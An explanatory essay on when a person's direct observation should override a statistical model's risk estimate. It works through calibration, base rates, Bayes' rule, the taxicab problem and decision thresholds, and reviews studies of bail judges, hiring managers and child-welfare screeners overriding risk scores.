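# When a person's own observation contradicts a model's risk estimate

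## What kinds of conflict arise between what a person sees and what a model estimates?

People judging a danger often have two sources of information about the same case. One is first-hand observation, which is what a person directly perceives or reads from an image or an instrument. The other is a model estimate, which is a probability or score that a statistical formula or an AI system computes from its inputs. Hospitals, weather services and chemical plants use both, and sooner or later the two conflict. Someone then has to decide whether to follow the estimate or override it, meaning act against it.

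In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, an early comparison of clinicians' judgement with formulas fitted to past cases. Much of the later research, including recent work on machine learning, starts from this book.

An operator on a night round at a chemical plant might smell gas near a compressor and be fairly sure that something is wrong, while a model in the control room estimates the risk of a leak at 2%. The estimate is based on pressure, flow, temperature and the maintenance record.

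### What the 2% means

The 2% estimate describes a group of cases. If the model is accurate, gas escaped in about 20 of every 1,000 past hours in which the recorded inputs looked as they do tonight. If the operator investigates the smell and finds a leak, the estimate may still have been sound, because this could be one of the 20 in every 1,000 such hours when gas escapes. Finding no leak wouldn't show that the estimate was right, either. To show that 2% was wrong, someone would have to collect many hours with that score and find leaks in, say, 100 of every 1,000.

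In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group figures to individuals. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes his argument that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport held that the delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that full knowledge of the causes would tell us which. By the same reasoning, gas is either escaping from the compressor or it isn't. Grove and Meehl (1996) replied with a game of Russian roulette in which a prisoner must choose between a six-chamber revolver with five live rounds and another with one. He will fire only once, so no aggregate is involved, but it would still be foolish of him to say that the odds make no difference.

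Choosing the group that should supply the odds is harder. Grove and Meehl used Meehl's own chance of dying within the year as an example. Life tables give one figure for a white man of 75. His damaged heart valve raises it, his daily five-mile walk lowers it, and the thickening of his left ventricle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its class, and ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 classes. Choosing among them is known as the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed taking the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a stable frequency, but as Grove and Meehl pointed out, stability comes in degrees, so the rule doesn't determine how narrow the class should be.

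In the plant, the operator's hour is one in which the sensors give tonight's readings and an experienced person smells gas. The model only has a frequency for all hours with tonight's readings, whether or not anyone smells gas.

### The basic measures, counted out

Calibration is the property that lets anyone read 2% as 2%. A model is calibrated if, of all the cases that receive a given score, the matching share turns out positive: of 100 hours scored at 10%, about 10 have a leak. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the formal version. For every score *r*,

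P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r,

where *s(X)* is the score of case *X*, and *Y* = 1 means that the outcome occurs. Calibration across all cases doesn't guarantee calibration within every group of cases. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor could achieve the latter, since for any imperfect one it is possible to define a group that consists entirely of its errors. The 2% could therefore be far too low for the hours in which somebody smells gas and slightly too high for the rest, while averaging out to exactly 2%.

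*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the reference class problem is a problem. It argues that different prediction methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, so people can choose a method that should be calibrated on the cases they care about. This is reasonable advice where such a method exists, but a plant that has never recorded its operators' reports of smells has no way to build one for cases where an operator smells something.

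The base rate is how common an outcome is in a group before anyone examines the case at hand. If 10 of 1,000 hours picked at random from the plant's history, regardless of the sensor readings, had a leak, the base rate is 1%. For the narrower group of hours with tonight's readings, the base rate is 2%, so the model's estimate is twice the usual risk.

Sensitivity and specificity apply once someone has chosen a score at which the alarm sounds. Suppose there is a leak in 10 of 1,000 hours. If the alarm sounds in 8 of those 10 hours, its sensitivity is 80%. If it stays silent in 891 of the 990 hours without a leak, its specificity is 90%. The other 99 hours bring false alarms, so only 8 of the 107 alarms are real. With a base rate this low, even a fairly good detector will mostly raise false alarms.

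AUC (the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms) measures how well a model ranks cases above non-cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Suppose a model gives scores of 30% and 4% to two hours with leaks, and scores of 10%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 1% to five hours without leaks. The hour with a leak has the higher score in nine of the ten possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.9. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

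A model can rank cases well and still produce useless percentages. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the ranking or the AUC, but no woman would then have an estimated risk above 1%. So even if the leak model has an excellent AUC, an operator can't tell from that whether its 2% estimate is accurate.

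Even if the 2% estimate is trustworthy, what to do depends on a decision threshold, which Van Calster and colleagues derive from how bad each of the two possible errors would be. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from several countries put the acceptable range anywhere from 5% to 40%. A gas leak can kill people and a walk to the compressor takes ten minutes, so a plant might well send someone to look at any risk above 1%. At that threshold, the smell and the 2% estimate are both reasons to check, so the operator does not override the model by going. If the threshold for shutting down the unit is 20%, shutting it down because of the smell alone would be an override.

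### Four reasons for a disagreement

A person may smell gas when a model estimates a 2% chance of a leak. The two can conflict for different reasons, and whether the person or the model is more likely to be right depends on the reason.

The operator may have private information about the case that nobody gave the model. Here the model uses pressure and flow and has no input for smells. This situation is common in business forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists a supply shortage and a planned promotion as examples of things a sales manager may know about but a formula may not include.

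In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tested whether physicians use information that a risk score lacks. They studied 2,893 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract and sorted them into 669 groups whose members matched on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a risk score for such patients. No formula that uses only those inputs can tell the members of a group apart, so a physician who sends home the right ones must be using other information. On average, the physicians' decisions did reflect such information. But most groups had only a few patients, so it was nearly impossible to tell for which patients the physicians' judgment added something. When the researchers instead grouped patients by total score, at most score levels the decisions to admit or discharge still predicted who would come to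 harm.

The more reliable a person's private information is, and the more closely it is tied to the danger, the more it favours the person over the model. It is a reason to correct the estimate, not discard it, because the same study found the risk scores highly competitive with the physicians overall. How far the smell should raise the 2% estimate depends on how much more often operators smell gas when there is a leak than when there is none.

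Another kind of conflict arises when the operator and the model have the same data but read them differently. In the control room, for example, she smells nothing but dislikes the shape of the pressure curve that also feeds the model. The model usually has the advantage here, and Recht explains why this is close to a mathematical necessity. If two of 100 hours with identical readings had a leak, calling all of them safe is right 98 times. Picking out one hour as a leak, using only the readings, replaces a 98% chance of being right about that hour with a 2% chance. Cleverness doesn't help because nothing in the readings distinguishes the hours with leaks. According to Grove and Meehl, people also do worse in practice because they weight the facts poorly and apply even those weights inconsistently from one case to the next.

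The argument holds only if the future resembles the past, the possible outcomes are few, and both sides are scored on their average over many cases. Recht calls it a rigged game because of the last condition, since a rule fitted to averages is bound to do well when scored by averages. But the average is a sensible measure for a plant that runs thousands of hours a year.

A conflict can also arise because the model's inputs are faulty or stale. Suppose the flow meter froze at two in the morning and the model has been computing from the same number ever since. The 2% may be accurate for plants with those readings, but the readings no longer describe this plant. An operator who can point to a specific fault, such as an open valve that the screen shows as closed, is very likely right to set the estimate aside. A general distrust of sensors is a much weaker reason to do so, because it doesn't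 identify a fault that a colleague could go and verify in a few minutes.

Finally, the case may be unlike those from which the developers built the model. For example, the plant may have switched to a different feed gas last week. The software will still print a normal-looking percentage. The person's experience also comes from the old feed gas, so the switch alone is not a reason for her to take over. Grove and Meehl argued similarly against clinicians who refused to use formulas from other clinics, saying that the "subjective equation" in a practitioner's head has just as much trouble with a new population. They added that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians where researchers tested it, it would still be ahead after losing 10% in a new setting.

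Ordinary differences of time and place are a weak reason to dismiss an estimate. ADNEX was developed on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and its AUC of 0.91 comes from women recruited between 2015 and 2019. A change in the mechanism that produces the danger is a much better reason. After such a change, the estimate should lose most of its weight, and the operator's view should gain weight only to the extent that it rests on knowledge that still applies. Her knowledge that escaping gas often smells might still apply if the new gas has a smell, but her sense of what a normal pressure curve looks like probably would not.

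### The broken leg

The standard illustration of private information comes from Meehl's 1954 book. A formula predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going on any Friday. An observer then learns that the professor has broken his leg. The observer drops the probability to nearly zero, and everyone agrees that the observer is right. (When Grove and Meehl retold the story in 1996 the figure was 84% and the professor was in a hip cast.)

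Meehl did not think this gave clinicians a general licence to overrule formulas, because he thought people see broken legs far too often. His paper with Grove gives a short argument for that last point. If a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for 100 cases and agree on 80, they score the same on those 80, and exactly one of them is right in each of the other 20. A clinician who was right in 12 of those 20 would finish four ahead overall. But comparative studies generally found clinicians level with the formula or behind it, so clinicians were not right in most of the cases where they departed from it. They tend not to notice, because they remember the formula's mistakes they caught better than the correct predictions they overruled.

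Grove and Meehl argue that the broken-leg example is so convincing because both the observation and its implication are nearly certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows how a cast restricts movement. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner has neither certainty. The smell of gas falls somewhere in between. An experienced operator can probably recognise it, though less reliably than a cast, and it might come from routine venting or from the plant next door.

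The argument has two weak points. First, as Grove and Meehl conceded, many disagreements involve no supposed broken leg, only different weights on the same facts, and many bad departures of that kind could hide a smaller number of good ones based on broken legs. Telling clinicians to stop acting on broken legs might then make their results worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure, and they recommended that clinicians set a high threshold for overruling a formula. Second, as Recht stresses, Meehl's question assumes that both sides have the same data. To the extent that the studies met that condition, they reveal little about an operator who smells something that the model has no data on.

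### How direct is "first-hand"?

Some observations are more direct than others. The operator at the compressor smells the gas herself. A radiologist looks at a machine-made image of the patient, and a weather forecaster reads a wind speed that an aircraft measured inside a storm hundreds of miles away. All three count as first-hand observers here because no statistical model comes between them and the evidence.

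Whether the model had the same evidence matters more than how directly the person observed it. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same mammogram are interpreting the same data, as in the case of the control room operator, however vivid the image is to the human eye. The forecaster may be better placed despite the distance, if the aircraft's measurement arrived after the model's last run.

A person's observation can also become an input to the model. Grove and Meehl insisted on separating the kind of data from the method of combining them. A formula can include a human impression, and one from 1941, which predicted how patients would respond to electroshock therapy, used a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient's character was more "anal" than "oral". A plant could add a box to its hourly log for the operator to tick when she smells gas. After enough hours and enough leaks, the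 developers could fit the model to that column as well, and its estimates would then take the smell into account.

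## How should one observation change a statistical estimate?

Suppose the plant has a log of 1,000 past hours in which the model's estimate was 2%, and the operators recorded on every round whether they smelled gas. Gas leaked in 20 of those hours, and operators smelled it in 16 of the 20. They also reported a smell in 98 of the 980 hours without a leak, because of routine venting, the plant next door or imagination. So there was a leak in 16 of the 114 hours with a reported smell. When the model's estimate is 2% and an operator smells gas, the risk of a leak is therefore 16/114, or about 14%.

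An operator who feels fairly sure of a leak is therefore too sure, since about six times out of seven there won't be one. A colleague in the control room who still relies on the 2% estimate is underestimating the risk by a factor of seven.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a single multiplication. It works with odds, which here are the number of hours with a leak for each hour without one:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio.

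Before an operator smells gas, the odds of a leak are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the danger is present than if it is absent. Operators smell gas in 80% of the hours with a leak and 10% of the hours without one, so the ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 49, a probability of 8/(8 + 49), which is again 14%.

Smelling nothing is also evidence, and it lowers the estimated risk from 2% to 0.45%, because 4 of the 886 logged hours without a smell had a leak. The original 2% was the average of the risks with and without a smell (14% and 0.45%), weighted by the number of hours in each group.

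The same arithmetic also applies when the model's estimate is high and the operator notices nothing. If the estimate is 60% over 1,000 hours, and operators smell leaks and imagine them at the same rates as before, they smell nothing in 120 of the 600 hours with a leak and in 360 of the 400 without. The risk when an operator smells nothing is therefore 120/480, or 25%. Her report cuts the estimated risk by more than half, but 25% is still too high to call the compressor safe.

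### When the model and the nose miss the same leaks

The calculations so far used the operators' record in hours when the model's estimate was 2%. A plant is more likely to know its operators' overall record. For example, if it had 200 leaks over several years and operators smelled 160 of them, their overall detection rate is 80%. That rate may not be right for the formula, because it covers all leaks rather than only those in hours with a 2% estimate.

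But the model gives low scores to leaks that barely disturb the pressure, and those tend to be small leaks, which are also hard to smell. Perhaps operators smelled only 6 of the 20 leaks that had a 2% score, and 154 of the other 180. They still smelled 80% of all leaks, but the likelihood ratio at a 2% score drops from 8 to 3. With the same 98 false reports, the risk after a smell is then 6/104, or 5.8%.

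The general rule has to carry the model's score through every term:

odds(leak | smell, score) = odds(leak | score) × P(smell | leak, score) / P(smell | no leak, score).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio among cases with this score. The formula does not include the operator's overall reliability, and using that instead could make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose routine venting causes most of the false smells and also makes the pressure dip, so hours with venting get high scores. Hours with a 2% score would then have fewer false smells, say 49 instead of 98. If operators still smell 16 of the 20 leaks, the risk after a smell rises to 16/65, or 25%. If they instead smelled all 20 leaks but had the original 98 false smells, the risk would be only 20/118, or 17%. At a low starting risk, the rate of false reports matters more than the rate of missed leaks.

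Sometimes the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation should not change the estimate. The control-room operator who dislikes the shape of the pressure curve may be reacting to a feature that the model has already taken into account. If so, among hours with the same score, she is as likely to feel uneasy in an hour without a leak as in an hour with one. The same is true of a smell once the developers have made it an input to the model, so an operator who raises the estimate because of that smell counts it twice.

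Two observers can also make the same error. If a second operator smells gas and her errors are unrelated to the first operator's, the odds rise from 8:49 to 64:49, and the risk is 57%. If both are smelling gas from the plant next door, the second report adds almost no information. To find out how much a second report adds, the operators' plant would have to look at hours in which one operator had already reported a smell, and count how often the second agreed when there was a leak and when there wasn't.

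### The taxicab problem

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference with a story about taxis. In the version in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The problem is to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

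In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve a Blue cab, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The other 85 would involve a Green cab, and he would call 17 of those Blue by mistake. So 12 of his 29 reports of a Blue cab would be right, which is 41%. The cab was therefore more likely Green, even though a witness who is right 80% of the time called it Blue. In odds, the prior of 15/85 times a likelihood ratio of 4 is 12/17.

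Tversky and Kahneman report that the median answer to the cab problem is typically 80%, which is also the most common answer. When they left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%, so people can use the share of cabs when they have no other evidence. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, swapped the colours and gave the problem mainly to applicants to the Hebrew University, as part of their entrance exams. Of those who answered, 36% said 80%, and only about 10% gave an answer near 41%. Changing the order of the facts or the numbers made little difference. Bar-Hillel concluded that people notice the share of cabs but think it is irrelevant.

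### Does the share of cabs bear on this cab?

In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought they had a reasonable argument. He argued that if one company bought more cabs, the witness would see no better or worse than before, so his testimony about a particular cab should be just as credible. An operator could make the same argument about her sense of smell, which works equally well whatever the model's estimate.

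The premise is true, but it only concerns the likelihood ratio. The witness mistakes one in five Green cabs for Blue however many there are, so when there are more Green cabs, he makes more of these mistakes and a larger share of his Blue reports are wrong. In a city with 50 Blue cabs and 50 Green ones, he would correctly call 40 cabs Blue and wrongly call 10 Blue, so the popular answer of 80% would be right. That answer is too high for a city with 15 Blue cabs and 85 Green ones.

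Another defence of the popular answer depends on what "right 80% of the time" means. Levin argues in *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem* (1999) that, in ordinary speech, the phrase means that when the witness says Blue, the cab is Blue 80% of the time. If so, the problem already gives the answer. He compares the witness to a marksman who hits the bull's-eye 55% of the time, and whose chance of hitting it on the next shot doesn't depend on how well the rest of his regiment shoots.

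Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, replies that the court could not have measured what Levin describes. It tested the witness on cabs whose colour it knew, so it learned how often he says Blue when the cab is Blue. On the night of the accident nobody knew whether the cab was Blue or Green, so to weigh his word the jurors need some idea of which was more likely. The marksman is a poor comparison because everyone knows which target he is aiming at.

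Sherry is right, and some arithmetic strengthens the case. Levin wants the witness to be equally trustworthy about both colours. But if 80% of his reports of a Blue cab were right and 20% of his reports of a Green cab were wrong, at least 20% of the cabs he saw would have to be Blue, and only 15% of the city's cabs are. He could have such a record in a test with equal numbers of each colour, but he could not keep it on the city's streets.

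Sherry also shows why a single figure for reliability isn't enough. A witness who correctly identifies 50% of Blue cabs and 85% of Green ones is right about 80% of the time if 15% of the cabs in the test are Blue, but 67.5% of the time if half are. His overall accuracy depends on the mix of cabs the court shows him, even though his accuracy for each kind of cab stays the same.

Bar-Hillel noted that people who already know how often a condition is present when a given sign appears don't need the base rate. For example, if the plant's log shows that 14% of smells at a 2% score turned out to be leaks, the operator can use the 14% directly. A training exercise in which instructors release gas and count how many operators notice gives only the 80% detection rate, which someone still has to combine with the rate of false smells and the model's estimate.

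Stein (2013), in *Are People Probabilistically Challenged?*, defends Cohen on broader grounds. He says the experimenters never told people whether the mix of cabs could affect the witness's ability to tell the colours apart, so people were entitled to assume that it couldn't. He adds that they could reasonably treat the witness's accuracy, rather than the colour of the city's cabs, as the relevant reference class. He also describes another kind of reasoning, in which evidence makes a conclusion probable by eliminating its rivals. On that view, the testimony rules out a Green cab, and the fleet figures become irrelevant.

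Courts may have their own reasons to prefer a witness to a statistic, but ignoring the statistic doesn't work for estimating what happened. A witness who mistakes one Green cab in five for a Blue one may have seen a Green cab even when he reports Blue. The calculation uses the same 20% error rate throughout, so it does not require the mix of cabs to affect his eyesight.

The doubters are right that 15% may be the wrong base rate. It is the share of Blue cabs in the whole city, but the calculation should use their share among the cabs that could have been in this accident. If half the cabs in that district at night are Blue, the answer is 80%. Bar-Hillel accepts that a figure for the district should replace the city-wide one, but adds that the city-wide figure should still get some weight if the local figure is only an estimate.

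People seem to be sensitive to this. When Tversky and Kahneman said that the two companies were about the same size but that Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell from 80% to 60%. The correct answer was still 41%, but people could now infer from the 85% figure that Green drivers were careless. In one of Bar-Hillel's variants, a pumping station has two motors, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a testing device that is right four times out of five identifies motor B as the cause. The median estimate of the probability that B was to blame was 40%, close to the correct answer of 41%.

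A good model's estimate is more relevant to the case than the taxi figures are. The 15% is the same for every accident in the city, whereas the 2% is based on tonight's readings. An operator who dismisses the 2% as a statistic about other nights has to explain why tonight's readings don't matter.

She can also consider the hours that have both a 2% score and a smell, which resemble this one more closely than hours chosen by either condition alone. If the log contains enough of them, the plant can count how many had a leak. If it doesn't, the plant can use Bayes' rule to calculate the figure from the model's estimate and the two rates at which operators report smells. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every probability is a probability given something, so the 2% and the 14% don't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't settle which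 conditions to use in practice. Reichenbach's rule is to take the narrowest class with enough cases. For the plant, that means using every condition that changes the risk and for which it has usable numbers.

### Observations that settle the matter alone

Bar-Hillel says that the base rate should be an important guide unless the evidence about the case is "extremely good". The odds formula shows how good it has to be. An observation needs a likelihood ratio of 49 to raise a 2% risk to 50%, and about 4,850 to raise it to 99%.

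An observation can have a ratio that large only if it hardly ever occurs without the danger. If operators smell gas in 10% of the hours without a leak, the ratio can't exceed 10, even if they smell every leak. Tversky and Kahneman describe a medical example in which other researchers asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Almost half said that someone with a positive result has a 95% chance of being ill. Even if the test catches every case, its likelihood ratio is only 20, and the correct answer is about 2%.

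Meehl's broken leg easily passes this kind of test. His formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema, so the odds that he stays at home are 1 to 9. Suppose people like him are 1,000 times as likely to have a fresh cast on Fridays when they stay at home as on Fridays when they go out. The odds become 1,000 to 9, and he has a 99% chance of staying at home. If the formula had given him a 99% chance of going, the cast would still leave a 91% chance that he stays at home. No plausible number from the formula would change the conclusion, so the observer barely needs to look at it.

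In the plant, a jet of vapour from a cracked flange could be like the cast. Suppose operators see a jet in only a quarter of leaks, but mistake steam for gas in just one of every 100,000 hours without a leak. The likelihood ratio is 25,000, so seeing a jet raises a 2% risk to 99.8%. A sign can therefore be decisive even if most leaks don't show it, as long as it is very rare when there is no leak. Because operators see no jet in most leaks, the risk only falls from 2% to about 1.5% if she looks and doesn't see one.

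An observer's confidence is a bad guide to whether an observation belongs in this group. An operator can be certain that she smells gas when the smell is coming from the plant next door. She needs to ask how often similar smells have turned out to have another source.

### From a risk to a decision

Whether 14% is high enough to act on depends on the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the risk after the observation, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the operator acts, she pays *F* when there is no leak, so on average acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. If she does nothing, she pays *M* when there is a leak, an average of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which works out as

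*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the action is to call out the emergency crew, and a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for calling is then 1/20, or 5%. Over 100 hours with exactly that risk, always calling would produce 95 false alarms, and never calling would produce 5 misses. Those outcomes are equally bad, so at that risk it makes no difference whether she calls.

She should call the crew at 14% and, though only just, at 5.8%, but not at 2%. The 5.8% figure came from 6 leaks and 98 false smells, and with 115 false smells it would have been slightly below 5%. A plant won't know such numbers very precisely, but it often doesn't need to. Any likelihood ratio above about 2.6 raises a 2% risk above the 5% threshold, so the people in charge can disagree about whether the ratio for a smell is 4 or 12 and still agree that she should call.

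Each action has its own threshold because a false alarm does more harm for some actions than for others. A 1% threshold for walking to the compressor implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a wasted walk, while a 20% threshold for shutting down the unit implies that a miss is only four times as bad as a needless shutdown. So a 14% risk justifies the walk and the emergency crew, but not the shutdown.

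A simple check may also change the risk estimate before anyone has to take a more burdensome step. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the result could change the decision. The width of that range depends on how reliable and how risky the test is. A portable gas detector is quick and harmless, so it would be worth using over a wide range of risks.

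### When one side should defer completely

Following the model alone means giving the operator's observation a likelihood ratio of 1. That gives the correct risk only if, among hours with the same score, she makes the observation equally often with and without a leak. Even an informative observation may not change a particular decision. If the model's estimate is 0.1%, a smell with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the risk to 0.8%, which is still below even the threshold for a walk. Following the model then leads to the same decision, although its estimate is too low.

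Following the operator alone is right only if the model's score would not change the risk once her observation is known. A cracked flange comes close to meeting this condition. The frozen flow meter can come closer, because a score computed from a dead instrument may be unrelated to whether gas is leaking tonight. Even then, her observation should be combined with the plant's overall base rate of 10 leaks in 1,000 hours. If operators smell 8 of those 10 leaks and report a smell in 99 of the 990 other hours, the risk when she reports a smell is 8/107, or 7.5%, and she should call the emergency crew but leave the unit running.

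## Do people who overrule a model know something it does not?

For decades, researchers approached this question by having a clinician and a formula predict the outcomes of the same cases, then counting which was right more often. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years, and found that formulas were 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of comparisons. Meehl had already written in 1986, as quoted by Alur and colleagues, that no other controversy in social science had so many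 varied studies pointing so uniformly in one direction.

The contests compared a formula with a person's separate judgment of every case. Someone who overrides a model sees its estimate, accepts it most of the time and departs from it in a few cases. Grove and Meehl conceded that a person who does worse than the formula overall may still be right to depart from it in some cases. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagreed about 20 patients, and she was right about eight. In three of the 20 she had seen the equivalent of a broken leg, and she was right about all three. The other 17 disagreements were ordinary hunches, of which five were right. If she had followed the formula except in the three broken-leg cases, she would have been right about 15 of the 20 patients, compared with 12 for the formula and eight for her unaided judgment.

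To find out whether real overrides resemble the three cases or the 17, researchers have to study people who work with a model and can overrule it.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines this question at firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and let managers hire against the test's recommendation. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on good private information, those who made the most exceptions should have had the best hires. The study compared managers rather than individual decisions, so a few of the exceptions could still have been well judged.

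The most detailed study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States. A simple points system used age, criminal record and current charges to score each defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime before trial. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so the researchers could evaluate their decisions by how well they predicted that misconduct.

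Judges are hard to score because a defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so nobody finds out what he would have done if the judge had released him. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for some decisions, and the person being studied chose which ones.

A study can't test whether judges have private information about defendants if it assumes that the people they jail would have behaved like the people they release with the same risk score. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 80, of whom eight (10%) commit misconduct, and jails 20 because something about them worries her. Under that assumption, she jailed 18 people who would not have committed misconduct and two who would. But if what worried her was a real sign of risk, perhaps 12 of the 20 would have committed misconduct.

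Angelova and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released just over 70% and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score and used the results to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if a judge had released the same number of people but chosen them by score. If the number were not held fixed, a lenient judge would look unskilled merely for taking more risks.

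About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although the margin of error is wide. The actual misconduct rate was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if the court had released everybody, so the defendants who were jailed would have been less likely, on average, to commit misconduct than those who were released.

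The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. Experience, sex and political party didn't predict who did well, and the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The only characteristic that stood out was a past career in law enforcement. Judges who had one were less likely to be in the better group.

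### What the better judges used

The researchers first checked whether the better judges simply made better use of the criminal record. For each group of judges, they trained a model to imitate the group's decisions using only facts the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs. So the groups probably differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked.

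Little of this came from observing the defendant first-hand. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report mentioned things that the points system ignored, such as homelessness, details of the charge and warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people whom an officer had flagged as a threat or who were charged with violence against an adult, although both of these did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

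Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

These details are less certain than the main result. The data were too noisy to rank individual judges, so the "better" group included every judge whose probability of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of these judges probably were worse. But the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, so the comparison still provides some evidence about skilled overriding.

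The 90% figure does not carry over to every court either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and risk scores and find mixed results. A well-known study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a model trained to imitate judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. This suggests that most of the judges' departures from their own habits were noise. But Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied a different risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, and found that it misclassified more defendants than judges working alone. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw that score followed its recommendation 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who didn't see it. Whether overrides do harm depends on how good the model is as well as on who overrules it.

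Pressure to follow the algorithm more closely may not help much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to accept recommendations to detain, but the misconduct rate hardly changed.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made it possible to see what people do when a model's estimate is wrong. Call screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, their screens showed a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. The screeners also heard the call and could look up the family's records. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen labelled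 the investigation mandatory, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

The county later discovered that the software had been feeding the model wrong inputs. Some database queries had returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. Using data on 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off.

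The screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator for almost 60% of those where the score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. When a call should have had the mandatory label, they sent an investigator about equally often whatever the screen showed, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They also caught some errors in the other direction, sending an investigator for 66% of all calls with the mandatory label but 57% of those where the label was a mistake. Below the highest scores, however, there was no clear sign that they recognised when a score was too high.

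The later visits suggest that the screeners were right about many of these families, beyond simply agreeing with the repaired software's score. Among investigated families in the same 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence also has the problem of selective labels, because nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners had declined.

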